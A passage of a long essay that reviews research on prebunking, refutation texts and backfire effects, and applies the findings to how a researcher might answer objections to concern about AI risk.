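Flagging 70% of the misleading posts afterwards puts people's threshold 0.52 below the centre of the misleading curve. If they also flag 38% of the sound posts, the threshold is 0.31 above the centre of the sound curve, so the centres are 0.31 + 0.52 = 0.83 apart, almost the same as before. People have lowered their threshold and learned almost nothing about which posts are misleading. If they still flag only 20% of the sound posts, the threshold is 0.842 above the centre of the sound curve. The distance between the centres is then 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37, which means people have become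 better at telling the posts apart.

The difference matters most when misleading posts are rare. If 5 posts in 100 are misleading, the suspicious readers would on average catch one more of them than before and wrongly reject 17 more sound posts.

A study with questions only about misleading items can't distinguish these cases. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants and reports that prebunking made misleading content less credible (*d* = 0.35) in the short term. That result fits either of the bottom two rows of the table. Some researchers did ask about true items, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found one paper that left those answers out of its main analysis and another that didn't report them.

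### The dispute over discrimination

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. They measured discrimination by the "area under the curve", which is roughly the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more believable than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. They also scored response bias from −1, for people who believe nearly everything, to 1, for people who reject nearly everything.

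In one experiment, 96 people played *Bad News* and a control group of 102 did not. Discrimination went from 0.73 to 0.75 among the players and from 0.70 to 0.71 in the control group, and neither change was statistically significant. But the players' bias score rose from 0.07 to 0.24, while the control group's rose only from 0.03 to 0.07. In another experiment, the players' discrimination stayed at 0.88 and their bias score rose from −0.16 to 0.14. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that, when the true and fake items were comparable, the games mainly made people more likely to call any news false.

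Their largest dataset fits that conclusion less well. Among 13,564 people who answered questions before and after playing *Bad News*, discrimination rose from 0.88 to 0.91, a gain they call almost negligible, and the bias score changed more. Yet players still believed the true items about as often as before and believed the fake ones less, as in the bottom row of the table.

The bias score rose anyway because it depends on how people treat both kinds of item. The same thing happens in the invented example if we measure bias as the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two curves. When people discriminate better, that distance shrinks from 0.42 to 0.16, which counts as greater suspicion even though they reject no more sound posts. A change in a bias score therefore doesn't by itself show that prebunking has made people believe true information less. We can't use this dataset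 to vindicate the game either, because it has no control group and only five news items, three of which the experimenters invented.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation games and videos both helped people tell reliable information from misinformation, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which draws on 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that inoculation did not improve this ability and made people more likely to judge information false.

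The two analyses cover different things, although their totals are similar. Simchon and colleagues studied inoculation alone. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once through their control groups. It also includes media literacy training, reminders to think about accuracy, payments for correct answers and an exercise in which people write letters to their elders. According to its supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received inoculation. The extended analysis, which accounts for the full 30,530, includes 2,711 people who received inoculation alone and 1,466 who received it with feedback. Because so few people received inoculation, failing to find a gain is weak evidence that there isn't one.

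The analyses also treat the data differently. The network meta-analysis turned rating scales into judgements of true or false, so someone who moved from "slightly unreliable" to "very unreliable" would count as not having changed. Where a scale had a midpoint, it treated midpoint answers as missing and excluded the people who gave them, and it lost 27.68% of participants overall. These choices could hide a modest improvement. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the average effect and the variation between experiments together, so data from large experiments can improve the estimates for small ones.

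A better model can't correct a flaw that all the experiments share. The psychologist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, which includes leading proponents of inoculation. If the group's fake items have obvious but unrealistic signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. The 33 experiments would then be little more convincing than one. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, and the new analysis moved him towards thinking that inoculation works.

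Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis covers more research groups, with 42 studies and 42,530 participants. In the corrected version, inoculation made misinformation seem less credible (*d* = −0.36) and real information more credible (*d* = 0.20), whereas general suspicion would have made both seem less credible. The average effect on discernment, the gap between ratings of true and false items, was also 0.20, but it came from only 12 studies.

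However, prebunking's effect on belief in true information varied widely between studies. Based on the reported figures, the prediction interval for the effect in the next similar study runs from about −0.50 to 0.90. If the assumptions behind that interval hold, prebunking would reduce belief in true information in more than a quarter of such studies.

Prebunking manipulation techniques probably makes people slightly better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, at least on material like that used in the lessons. The evidence for a gain covers far more inoculated people than the evidence against it. But some groups of players seem to have become more suspicious without becoming better judges, and nobody can yet predict when that will happen. These analyses mostly concern whether people can sort news items, so they provide little evidence about prebunking a particular argument, as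 the researcher would.

### How long it lasts, and what happens outside the laboratory

McGuire expected protection to grow at first, while people looked for arguments, and then fade. Banas and Rains found instead that resistance was about the same immediately and after a moderate delay, and declined after two weeks. This fits the experiment by Fransen and colleagues, in which people were still partly protected after two to seven days. Longer delays remain poorly studied, and 35 of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues measured effects immediately.

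In the network meta-analysis, by contrast, people were better at telling true information from false three to four weeks after the lesson, but they were also more inclined to call information false. The estimate combines several kinds of lesson, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone would remember the answer to a particular argument for a month.

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer protection in a study on Instagram. British users aged 18 to 34 saw a 19-second video that warned them about emotional manipulation, using an invented headline that linked yoga to cancer as an example. One to ten days later, a poll asked users to identify the technique in another invented headline. Of those who had watched at least half of the video, 59.6% chose correctly, compared with 38.2% of a control group.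 Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

A gap of 21 points is large for such a short video. An earlier YouTube campaign, which van der Linden and colleagues also describe, raised recognition of techniques by about 5 to 10%, measured within a day. But the Instagram study didn't assign people to groups at random, and the groups answered the poll at very different rates. The researchers got 403 answers from each group, but they had to target 188,137 control users and only 45,285 users who had watched the video. People who watch half of an advertisement about manipulation and then answer a quiz may be more attentive than the average user, and might have done better even without the video.

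The poll also had only one headline, which was manipulative, and two possible answers. A user who had learned to see emotional manipulation everywhere would have answered correctly. As the invented example shows, we also need to know how often users would have said the same of an honest headline, which the poll didn't measure.

The five-month result has further problems. Van der Linden and colleagues probably polled different people the second time, and the number of answers fell in the video group but not in the control group. They suggest that a lesson about a single technique lasts because it is easy to remember. That is plausible, but the more motivated users may also have been the ones who replied. The researcher would be unwise to assume that one answer in one talk will protect her listeners for five months. If she expects them to meet the objection again, she could repeat the answer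 after a couple of weeks, when protection seems to start fading.

### When people stop believing true information

Broad warnings carry the clearest risk of making people doubt true information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe a 2020 experiment in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Stafford cites experiments, published in 2024 by Hoes and colleagues, in which prominent interventions against misinformation reduced false beliefs but increased scepticism. The training videos tested in 12 EU countries had a similar side effect.

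People can avoid this trade-off. In the network meta-analysis, paying participants for correct answers made them better at telling true items from false ones without making them readier to call items false. Some of them could evidently already tell the difference when they had a reason to try. A warning may lead people to reject more items without motivating them to check whether those items are true.

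This is a reason for the researcher not to tell an audience that "sceptics will try to convince you that AI is harmless". Listeners could use that warning to dismiss Fortnow's argument, which nobody has refuted, as easily as the crude post. The researcher's chess example addresses one bad inference and gives listeners no reason to distrust anything else sceptics tell them.

She could check whether it works that way by giving her answer to some listeners, chosen at random, and not to others. A week later, both groups would read the crude objection and Fortnow's argument and rate how good each one is. If her answer has improved listeners' judgement, the group that heard it should rate the crude objection lower than the other group does, and Fortnow's argument about the same. If that group rates both lower, she has probably made them more suspicious of sceptics in general.

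## Do refutation texts correct misunderstandings of AI risk?

Some of the researcher's listeners will already believe that a machine without feelings can't be dangerous, so prebunking comes too late for them. Science teachers have the same problem with students who arrive believing that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun. Educational psychologists have been testing refutation texts as a remedy since the 1980s.

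A refutation text usually has three parts: the misconception, a denial and the correct account. An example in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) begins with the common belief that the peregrine falcon is on the US government's list of endangered and threatened species, then denies it and explains that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. Experimenters usually compare a refutation text with an expository text, which gives the correct account without mentioning the misconception.

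### One misconception, written two ways

Suppose the researcher wants to correct the belief that an AI would need consciousness or malice to be dangerous. Her expository paragraph might read:

> An AI system with a target will favour whatever actions reach that target. If the target leaves out something important, the system can do harm even without feelings or ill will. For example, a hospital scheduling system whose sole target is short average waits might keep postponing the patients who take longest to treat.

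The refutation version puts two sentences in front of the same explanation.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| States the misconception | "Many people think that an AI would have to be conscious, or wish us harm, before it could be dangerous." |
| Says that it is wrong | "That is a mistake." |
| Explains the correct account | "An AI system with a target will favour whatever actions reach that target…" (and so on, as above) |

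A reader could agree with the whole expository paragraph and still believe that dangerous machines must be conscious, because she never compares the two ideas. The refutation version makes her compare them, according to the Knowledge Revision Components framework, which the psychologists Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien proposed. The refutation's first sentence reminds her of her old belief, and she reads the explanation while she is still thinking about it, so both ideas are in her mind at once ("co-activation"). She notices that they conflict and connects the new one to things she already knows, such as how hospitals behave when they have targets to meet.

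On this account, she never erases the old belief. When somebody mentions dangerous AI a month later, both ideas come to mind, and the one with more connections tends to hold her attention. If so, the explanation matters as well as the denial. *Augmenting the Refutation Text Effect with Analogies and Graphics* (2016) likewise suggests that refutation texts work best when they support the correct idea with a network of causes.

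The hospital example shows that a system can do harm without feelings, but not that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Fortnow could accept all of it. If the researcher added "and so AI may wipe us out" to the last part, she would be presenting a disputed conclusion as part of the correction.

### How much the refutation adds

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 294 effect sizes from 71 articles with 10,265 participants. Readers of refutation texts held more accurate beliefs afterward than readers of other texts (*g* = 0.37) and fewer inaccurate ones (*g* = −0.38). A *g* of 0.37 means that about 64% of the refutation group scored above the comparison group's median. The meta-analysis found no sign of widespread backfire.

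The comparison groups also read about the subject, so 0.37 is roughly the effect of adding a refutation to the correct account. The whole text should do more for someone who would otherwise read nothing. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people rated how strongly they believed a misconception about psychology. One group then had a neutral conversation with an AI, and its ratings averaged 86. People who read a textbook-style refutation finished about 27 points below that group, and people who discussed the misconception with an AI finished about 37 points below it.

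The effects of refutation texts seem to vary more than Danielson and colleagues conclude. They report that refutation texts consistently do better than other texts, but their prediction interval for accurate beliefs runs from −0.53 to 1.26, so the other text should do better in about one comparison in five. They tested 26 possible explanations for the variation, including features of the texts, the readers and the experiments, and none accounted for it.

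Schroeder and Kucera had found a similar average, a *g* of 0.41 across 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. In Schroeder and Kucera's data, comparisons from journals averaged 0.45, but the six from dissertations averaged 0.11. When they adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing, the overall average fell to 0.28. Danielson and colleagues included 18 unpublished articles and found a smaller gap (0.39 for published studies and 0.31 for unpublished ones), which could be due to chance.

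Most of these experiments took place in a course or with an experimenter or teacher present, whereas the researcher's readers will more often be alone with a web page. Only four studies in the larger meta-analysis resembled that situation, and they leave the size of the effect uncertain. Danielson and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 when they compared final scores, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.58, but 0.58 when they compared changes in scores.

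The type of comparison text made no clear difference either. Refutation texts had an advantage in final scores of 0.55 over two-sided texts that left the misconception unanswered and 0.39 over one-sided texts. The order reversed for change in scores, where the advantage was 0.34 over the two-sided texts and 0.44 over the one-sided ones.

### Two weeks later

Danielson and colleagues also report that the benefit did not depend on how long after reading people took the test. But they measured the delay in minutes and rounded the rate of change to three decimal places, so a decline of 0.00001 per minute would round to zero even though it would reduce the effect by 0.2 within two weeks. Schroeder and Kucera's results are easier to interpret, with an average effect of 0.39 for tests on the same day and 0.43 for tests between eight days and a month later. However, the two averages come from different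 studies, so they don't show what happens to the same readers over time.

Mason and Geller (2025) did follow the same readers in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*. They gave 95 undergraduates texts on six scientific misconceptions, three with a refutation and three without. The table shows how often the students judged the misconceptions to be true.

| Text | Before reading | Just after | Two weeks later |
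|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Belief in the misconceptions was still 32 points lower two weeks after people read a refutation text, compared with 21 points lower after an expository text. Most of the refutation text's extra benefit lasted.

Remembering a correction is easier than applying it somewhere new. In one experiment in *knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* (2021), readers failed to apply what they had learned from a refutation to a new text when more time passed between the two. Someone who understood the hospital example on Monday might not think of it the following week, when a colleague says that chatbots are harmless because they don't want anything, so the researcher may have to make the connection for them again.

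### Is it really the refutation?

In a 2021 critical review of this research, Zengilowski and colleagues found that a few topics, including Newtonian physics, genetically modified food, evolution and vaccines, accounted for nearly half of the articles, and that most studies used only one topic. Danielson and colleagues answer part of this criticism by comparing subjects. The average benefit was 0.54 in physics, 0.43 in the life sciences, 0.40 in the geosciences and 0.34 in the social sciences, and the differences could be due to chance. Mason and Geller also found no sign that the benefit varied between their six topics. The evidence therefore doesn't depend on a single subject, but it still comes from subjects with textbook answers.

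The review also questioned the use of pretests, which all but 14% of the reviewed articles included. If a pretest asks whether an AI must be conscious to be dangerous, the question may bring the misconception to mind, which is part of what the refutation is meant to do. People who come across an article online don't answer such a question first.

Danielson and colleagues tried to address this by calculating the effect on final scores (0.37) separately from the effect on changes since the pretest (0.36). But 98 of the 222 effects on final scores came from studies that also supplied pretest scores, so the two figures don't compare people who took a pretest with people who didn't. Danielson and colleagues also describe an unpublished experiment by Jin and colleagues that does make that comparison. People who took the pretest did better, but readers of refutation texts still did better than readers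 of expository ones. The pretest probably inflates the benefit but doesn't cause it.

Another criticism is that refutation texts may be longer, more coherent or better at explaining causes, so their advantage might not come from the refutation. Schroeder and Kucera found an average benefit of 0.45 even when the two texts differed in length by less than 10%. Danielson and colleagues used software to score the texts for features such as cohesion and simplicity, and differences between the paired texts did not predict the size of the benefit. Only about 30 studies had these scores, though.

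Comparisons between texts that differ only in the refutation are more informative, but their results conflict. Mason and Geller used nearly identical texts and found a clear advantage for the refutation text. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, the refutation text added one sentence to an explanation about blood flow, pressure or resistance, and students in both groups improved by about 23 percentage points. The physiology test asked students to solve new problems, which may be harder to influence than agreement with a statement they have just read about.

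The evidence for co-activation is also mixed. Students in Mason and Geller's study found refutation texts more surprising than expository ones, and the more surprised they were, the more often they changed their minds. This fits the idea that people notice a conflict, although surprise may also reflect careful reading. Danielson and colleagues argue that a basic process in working memory probably explains the benefit, because nothing else they tested did. But if co-activation is the explanation, refutations should help more in samples that exclude people who already hold accurate beliefs. Measured by final scores, the average effect was 0.37 in those samples and 0.42 in the others. More cohesive texts, which should make the misconception and the correction easier to connect, did no better.

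### Understanding the claim without caring more about it

Danielson and colleagues expected refutation texts to change attitudes and emotions too. In the seven studies that measured attitudes, the average effect was 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.28. Effects on positive emotions (0.24) and negative emotions (−0.04) were also indistinguishable from zero. Seven studies are few, but the average effect on accurate beliefs, 0.37, lies above the interval for attitudes, so attitudes probably did move less. Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* describes an experiment that did find a difference in emotions. The 152 students in it encountered misinformation, and those who read a refutation had fewer misconceptions and felt more positive about the subject than those who read just the facts.

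Attitudes rarely depend on a single belief, so it isn't surprising that they move less. A reader may learn from the hospital example that the case for AI risk doesn't require conscious machines, but be no more worried than before because he still thinks that capable AI is a century away or that climate change matters more.

A survey by Rethink Priorities suggests that refutation texts might change concern very little. In the survey, 31% disagreed that extinction risk should be a priority, and 5% of those, or about 1.6% of the public, said AI was incapable of harm. If a refutation text halved the number who thought so, as in Mason and Geller's experiment, it would remove the stated objection of fewer than 1 American in 100. More people may share the misconception without giving it as their reason, but correcting it would have even less bearing on why they disagree.

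A political example shows the same distinction. *Refutation Texts* (2019) tested corrections of misconceptions about two disputed American education policies, charter schools and the Common Core standards for what pupils should learn. Counting only factual knowledge, not opinions, Schroeder and Kucera calculated effects of 0.41 and 0.79 for its two experiments. People who disagree about whether schools should adopt the Common Core can agree on what it contains. Similarly, people who disagree about AI risk can agree that the argument for it doesn't assume consciousness.

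This is better evidence about disputed subjects than Danielson and colleagues' comparison. They found that refutations worked about as well on controversial topics (0.46) as on others (0.39), but they classified topics by field, so everything in zoology, genetics and cognitive psychology counted as controversial, presumably including much that isn't disputed.

To measure understanding separately from concern, the researcher could ask readers to explain in their own words why someone might consider an unconscious machine dangerous, and then ask how worried they are. The first question is open-ended because a survey that only asks for agreement can miss improvements in understanding. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, people who had read refutations gave better explanations than people who had read other texts, but did no better on true-or-false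 questions.

### Trying the same form on a forecast

The objection that human-level AI is decades away looks as if it would fit the same three parts.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| States the misconception | "Many people think that human-level AI is decades away." |
| Says that it is wrong | "That is a mistake." |
| Explains the correct account | "Human-level AI will arrive in…" |

Nobody can finish the last sentence with an established date. Anyone who doubts the claim about the falcon can check the list, but there is no such list for when human-level AI will arrive. The researcher can cite rapid progress as evidence that it may come sooner, but that is a forecast, even if it turns out to be right. Without an established answer, she has no grounds for the second part either. *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* describes a good refutation text as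 one that says the new idea is true and gives enough evidence for it, and she can't yet do that for any date.

Experts disagree about which beliefs are misconceptions, so one expert could write a refutation text against another's view. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that people rule it out as impossible, while another answered that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all".

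A refutation text that gives a researcher's date for human-level AI might well persuade people. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues in which some people read a popular myth about the brain followed only by "This statement is false", while others also read an explanation. The bare denial reduced belief just as much, and the effects lasted similarly well over a month. Those readers apparently took the writer's word for it, which did no harm because the statements really were false. Readers who took a researcher's word about the date of human-level AI would become more confident of something that nobody knows.

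The researcher can still use a refutation text to correct factual misunderstandings about the forecast. One expert in the survey complained that people think the warnings are only about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Anyone who reads Grace's outline of the argument can check that it covers any highly capable system with harmful goals. The researcher could therefore state the misconception, say that it is wrong and explain what the warnings cover. She can also give her reasons for expecting human-level AI sooner and say how unsure she is, but she should not tell readers who expect it later that they are mistaken.

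## Can an answer strengthen the objection it attacks?

A refutation text begins by repeating the misconception it attacks. Psychologists used to advise teachers and journalists not to do this because they feared it would make corrections backfire. If the same can happen with objections to AI risk, the researcher might do harm by answering the post about desires, even if her answer is right.

An answer could strengthen an objection in several ways. Repeating the objection may make it familiar. Readers may resist an answer that threatens their politics or identity. A poor answer may convince them that no good one exists. They may also react against the person answering because she is rude or seems to have something to gain.

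### Repeating the objection

People tend to believe what sounds familiar, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A week after reading the researcher's rebuttal, a follower might remember something about AI having no desires, forget the chess program, and believe the idea because it sounds familiar.

The usual evidence for this fear is an unpublished 2007 experiment by Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon and Norbert Schwarz. They gave people a flyer that listed "myths" about the flu vaccine beside "facts". Half an hour later, these readers remembered a substantial share of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had not seen the flyer. Ecker and colleagues call this the only clear demonstration of the effect. In an earlier experiment by Skurnik's group, repeated corrections led older adults to misremember myths as facts after three days, but there was no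 comparison group that never saw the myths.

Later experimenters mostly failed to find the effect. Cameron and colleagues tested several ways of presenting flu-vaccine information, including the original flyer, and questioned people a week later. Every version reduced misconceptions. The versions with myths and facts side by side did best, and the facts-only sheet did worst. In *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson could not reproduce a 2017 experiment in which corrections seemed to strengthen vaccine myths.

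Those myths were probably familiar already, so one more repetition may have made little difference. Repetition can add more to the familiarity of an obscure claim, so Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick used obscure claims in their three experiments, with 1,718 participants in total. They also made the corrections as forgettable as they could, showing only the claim, the word "FALSE" and a red cross. The table shows how far people's reasoning agreed with the claims a week later, on a scale from 0 to 10.

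| Experiment | Saw nothing | Saw only the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3, with an easy memory task | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, with a hard memory task | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The gap in the first experiment was statistically significant and looks like a small backfire. But when the experimenters asked directly whether the claims were true, the two groups rated them almost identically. The second experiment repeated the first with more people, and the gap disappeared. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of dots while they read each correction. With an easy pattern, the corrections reduced agreement. With a hard pattern, which should have left people with a vague sense of familiarity and little memory of the red cross, the corrections neither reduced nor increased it.

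Ecker and colleagues then pooled the experiments and calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The reasoning scores were about nine times more likely if the corrections had no effect than if they had one. The direct ratings of belief were inconclusive, although people who had seen the corrections gave slightly lower ratings on average.

No difference after a week is still a poor result for a correction. In the second experiment, people who answered about a minute after seeing only the corrections averaged 3.65, so the corrections worked at first, but their effect was gone within a week. If the researcher replies "this is false" to an obscure post and gives no reason, she will probably do her readers' beliefs no lasting harm and little lasting good. Whether she should bring the post to new readers at all is a separate question.

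Autry and Duarte (2021), in *Correcting the unknown*, found some contrary evidence. Some participants read stories that denied something nobody had suggested, such as "the car was not blue". In one experiment, they were more inclined to think of the car as blue than participants who read no denial. In a second experiment with a wider range of stories, the difference was not statistically significant. An unprompted denial is odd, and readers may have assumed there was a reason for it. The researcher can avoid that problem by saying who makes an objection and why she is addressing it.

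A rebuttal may also reinforce the way an objection frames the issue, a risk that none of these experiments measured. Ecker and colleagues give the example of an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax". People may believe him and still start thinking of climate policy as a matter of taxes. If the researcher says that nobody expects killer robots to rise up in hatred, her readers may accept the point but go on thinking of AI risk as science fiction. Ecker and colleagues suspect that repeating such a frame does more damage than repeating the false claim, but they offer this as a subject for research. She can avoid the problem by talking about the hospital scheduling system without mentioning robots.

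### Threatening the reader's worldview

Political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the backfire effect famous in 2010 with *When Corrections Fail*. They gave students mock news stories, one of which suggested that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions of that story added the official finding that it had none. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to say that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who didn't. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue with an unwelcome correction may think of so many reasons against it that they end up more convinced of their original belief. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) explains that such an effect would make correcting fake news counterproductive.

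Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the same effect in a much larger study of more than 10,000 people and 52 political issues. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *The elusive backfire effect*, participants read misleading statements by American politicians and said how much they agreed, either immediately or after reading a correction. Wood and Porter chose issues that divided Americans, where a backfire should have been most likely, and found no correction that reliably produced one. They first saw something like the original result for Iraq's weapons, but it disappeared when they worded the question more simply.

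A change of wording could remove the effect, which suggests that the measurement was at fault. Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested this in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* by asking people to rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart. The claims ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite contains meat. One group read corrections after the first rating, and the other did not. The researchers then counted how often a person's belief in a claim rose by at least two points on an eleven-point scale.

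In the first experiment, with 388 people, belief rose that much in an average of 12.65% of cases among people who had read the corrections, and in 24.03% of cases among people who had read none. Without that comparison, a reader might conclude that corrections backfire on one person in eight. Some of the people who read no correction may have believed the claims more because they had now seen them twice, and others just answered inconsistently. In both experiments, none of the 21 claims gained belief significantly more often with a correction than without one.

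How often correcting a claim appeared to backfire depended largely on how much people's answers about it changed when they had read no correction. This unreliability explained 37% of the variation between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Corrections were no more likely to backfire when people considered the claim important or had believed it strongly. They did seem to backfire more often on unfamiliar claims, but people also gave less stable answers about those, so it is hard to separate the effects of unfamiliarity and unreliability.

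Swire-Thompson and colleagues also point out that researchers had found worldview backfires only in subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones. Splitting an audience by party, education and strength of opinion produces many comparisons, and a few will look like backfires by chance. These experiments don't rule out a backfire among the most committed believers, whom online panels rarely include, but they give little reason to expect one in an ordinary audience.

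They also give her a reason to ask several questions when she surveys her own listeners. Many people have never thought much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so their answers to a single question may change within a few days, and she could easily mistake the change for an effect of her talk.

Nyhan has changed his view. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, he concludes that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, but the gains often fade or people hear the false claim again from politicians and media they prefer. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* adds that worldview affects what people choose to read. Somebody who thinks AI risk is an industry marketing campaign may never open the researcher's article, so if his opinion hasn't changed a year later, that isn't evidence that her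 answer backfired.

### Giving a bad answer, or too many

In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty had students read arguments for a compulsory exam and try to think of objections. Students became surer of their original opinion if they believed they had resisted strong arguments, but not if they believed the arguments were weak. Apparently people find it reassuring to withstand the best arguments from the other side.

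A weak rebuttal is therefore most dangerous when the audience takes it for the strongest one available. If a student answers Fortnow poorly, Fortnow's readers can assume that an expert would do better, but they can't assume this if the poor answer comes from a well-known AI safety researcher. However, Tormala and Petty measured how certain people were of their opinions, and people can become more certain without their opinions becoming more extreme.

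An experiment by Craig McKenzie, Susanna Lee and Karen Chen, also from 2002, tests something closer to a rebuttal. In *When Negative Evidence Increases Confidence*, people read one side's case in a dispute and then the other's. When the second case was weak, it could leave them more confident in the first side than they were before reading it. McKenzie and colleagues explain that people have some idea of how strong a reasonable case should be, and count anything weaker as evidence for the other side.

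Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found a related result in *When Good Evidence Goes Bad* (2011). People who were given a weak reason to think that a policy would succeed judged success less likely than people who were given no reason, even though a separate group agreed that the reason counted in the policy's favour. Fernbach and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. They think that people focus on the one weak cause they are given and forget that there may be others.

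That would be a mistake, but losing confidence after a weak answer can also be rational. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a good answer to Fortnow's argument about agency exists. She expects that an expert would give a weak answer 20% of the time if a good one existed, and 80% of the time if none did. The expert then gives a weak answer. The probability that a good one exists is now

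(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

The listener now has good reason to take Fortnow more seriously, although the expert said nothing in his favour. The chess example could have the same effect if the researcher offers it as a reply to Fortnow, because his readers will notice that it answers only the cruder objection. She would do better to say which parts of his argument she can answer and which she can't.

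None of these experiments used objections to AI risk, and several measured opinions on subjects people cared little about. But they do show that an argument can make people less inclined to accept its conclusion, and they suggest plausible reasons why.

The evidence for "overkill", the idea that too many good arguments can backfire, is much weaker. In the 2011 *Debunking Handbook*, John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky warned that three arguments might work better than twelve, because people prefer a simple myth to a complicated correction. The advice drew partly on experiments in which people had to think of arguments themselves, which is harder than reading somebody else's. People may take the difficulty of thinking of twelve as a sign that the case is weak.

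Ullrich Ecker, Lewandowsky and two colleagues tested the warning directly in *Refutations of Equivocal Claims* (2019). Four to six counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did. Irrelevant counterarguments didn't reduce it, so people weren't simply counting arguments. The claims being rebutted were equivocal rather than plainly false, which makes this experiment more relevant to AI risk than most. We can't tell from it what happens after twelve arguments, or fifty. But O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that more evidence usually persuades better also suggests that the researcher needn't leave out good arguments for fear of overkill, though she should leave out bad ones.

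### Tone

In *Do the Right Thing* (2020), Leticia Bode, Emily Vraga and Melissa Tully tested whether the tone of a correction changes its effect. Participants saw a false post about the benefits of raw milk, which other users corrected in a neutral, friendly or rude tone. The corrections reduced false beliefs, and tone made no clear difference. But the participants were onlookers, and a rude reply may still make the person being corrected hold their view more firmly.

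In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) sent corrections to 2,228 people who had said they would share a false news story. Some corrections were direct and others hedged, and some gave a short explanation and others a long one. Neither choice had much effect on whether people replied or accepted the correction. People who scored higher on analytic and open-minded thinking were more accepting, whatever the style. The format of a correction also seems to matter little, based on four experiments that Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) report in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

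Incivility may do more damage to the discussion as a whole. In *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Ashley Anderson and colleagues showed people a blog post about nanotechnology, followed by either polite or rude comments from other readers. They report that the rude comments drove people with different prior attitudes further apart in how risky they thought the technology was. The comments were not rebuttals, so this is indirect evidence. But nanotechnology was unfamiliar to most people, as the idea of catastrophic AI still is to many, and a rude exchange under the researcher's post could polarise her readers even if her own reply is polite.

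Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly, and even less when the speaker quantifies it. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that people trusted a figure and its source slightly less when they learned that it was uncertain, mostly when the uncertainty was described in words instead of a numerical range. If the researcher is unsure when human-level AI will arrive, she can give a range of dates, which would tell her readers more than "It's all very uncertain" and might keep more of their trust.

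Intellectual humility may make people more receptive. Jonah Koetke and colleagues (2024) described scientists to people as either willing or unwilling to admit they might be wrong. People trusted the humble scientists more and were more inclined to believe their research. Some of that difference may come from arrogance lowering trust rather than humility raising it, since few scientists are as stubborn as the unhumble ones described. Either way, researchers have little reason to hide their doubts for fear that people will stop listening.

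*Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that corrections were more effective when presented as fact-checks than when presented as one side of a scientific disagreement. A campaigner might therefore be tempted to "fact-check" the forecast that human-level AI is decades away, which would mislead people in the same way as a refutation text about it.

### Who gives the answer

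Many people now get answers from AI systems owned by companies with interests of their own. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how much suspicion of bias affects an AI system's ability to persuade, and registered their main hypothesis in advance. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one opinion about economic policy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these opinions with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change the person's mind without saying anything untrue.

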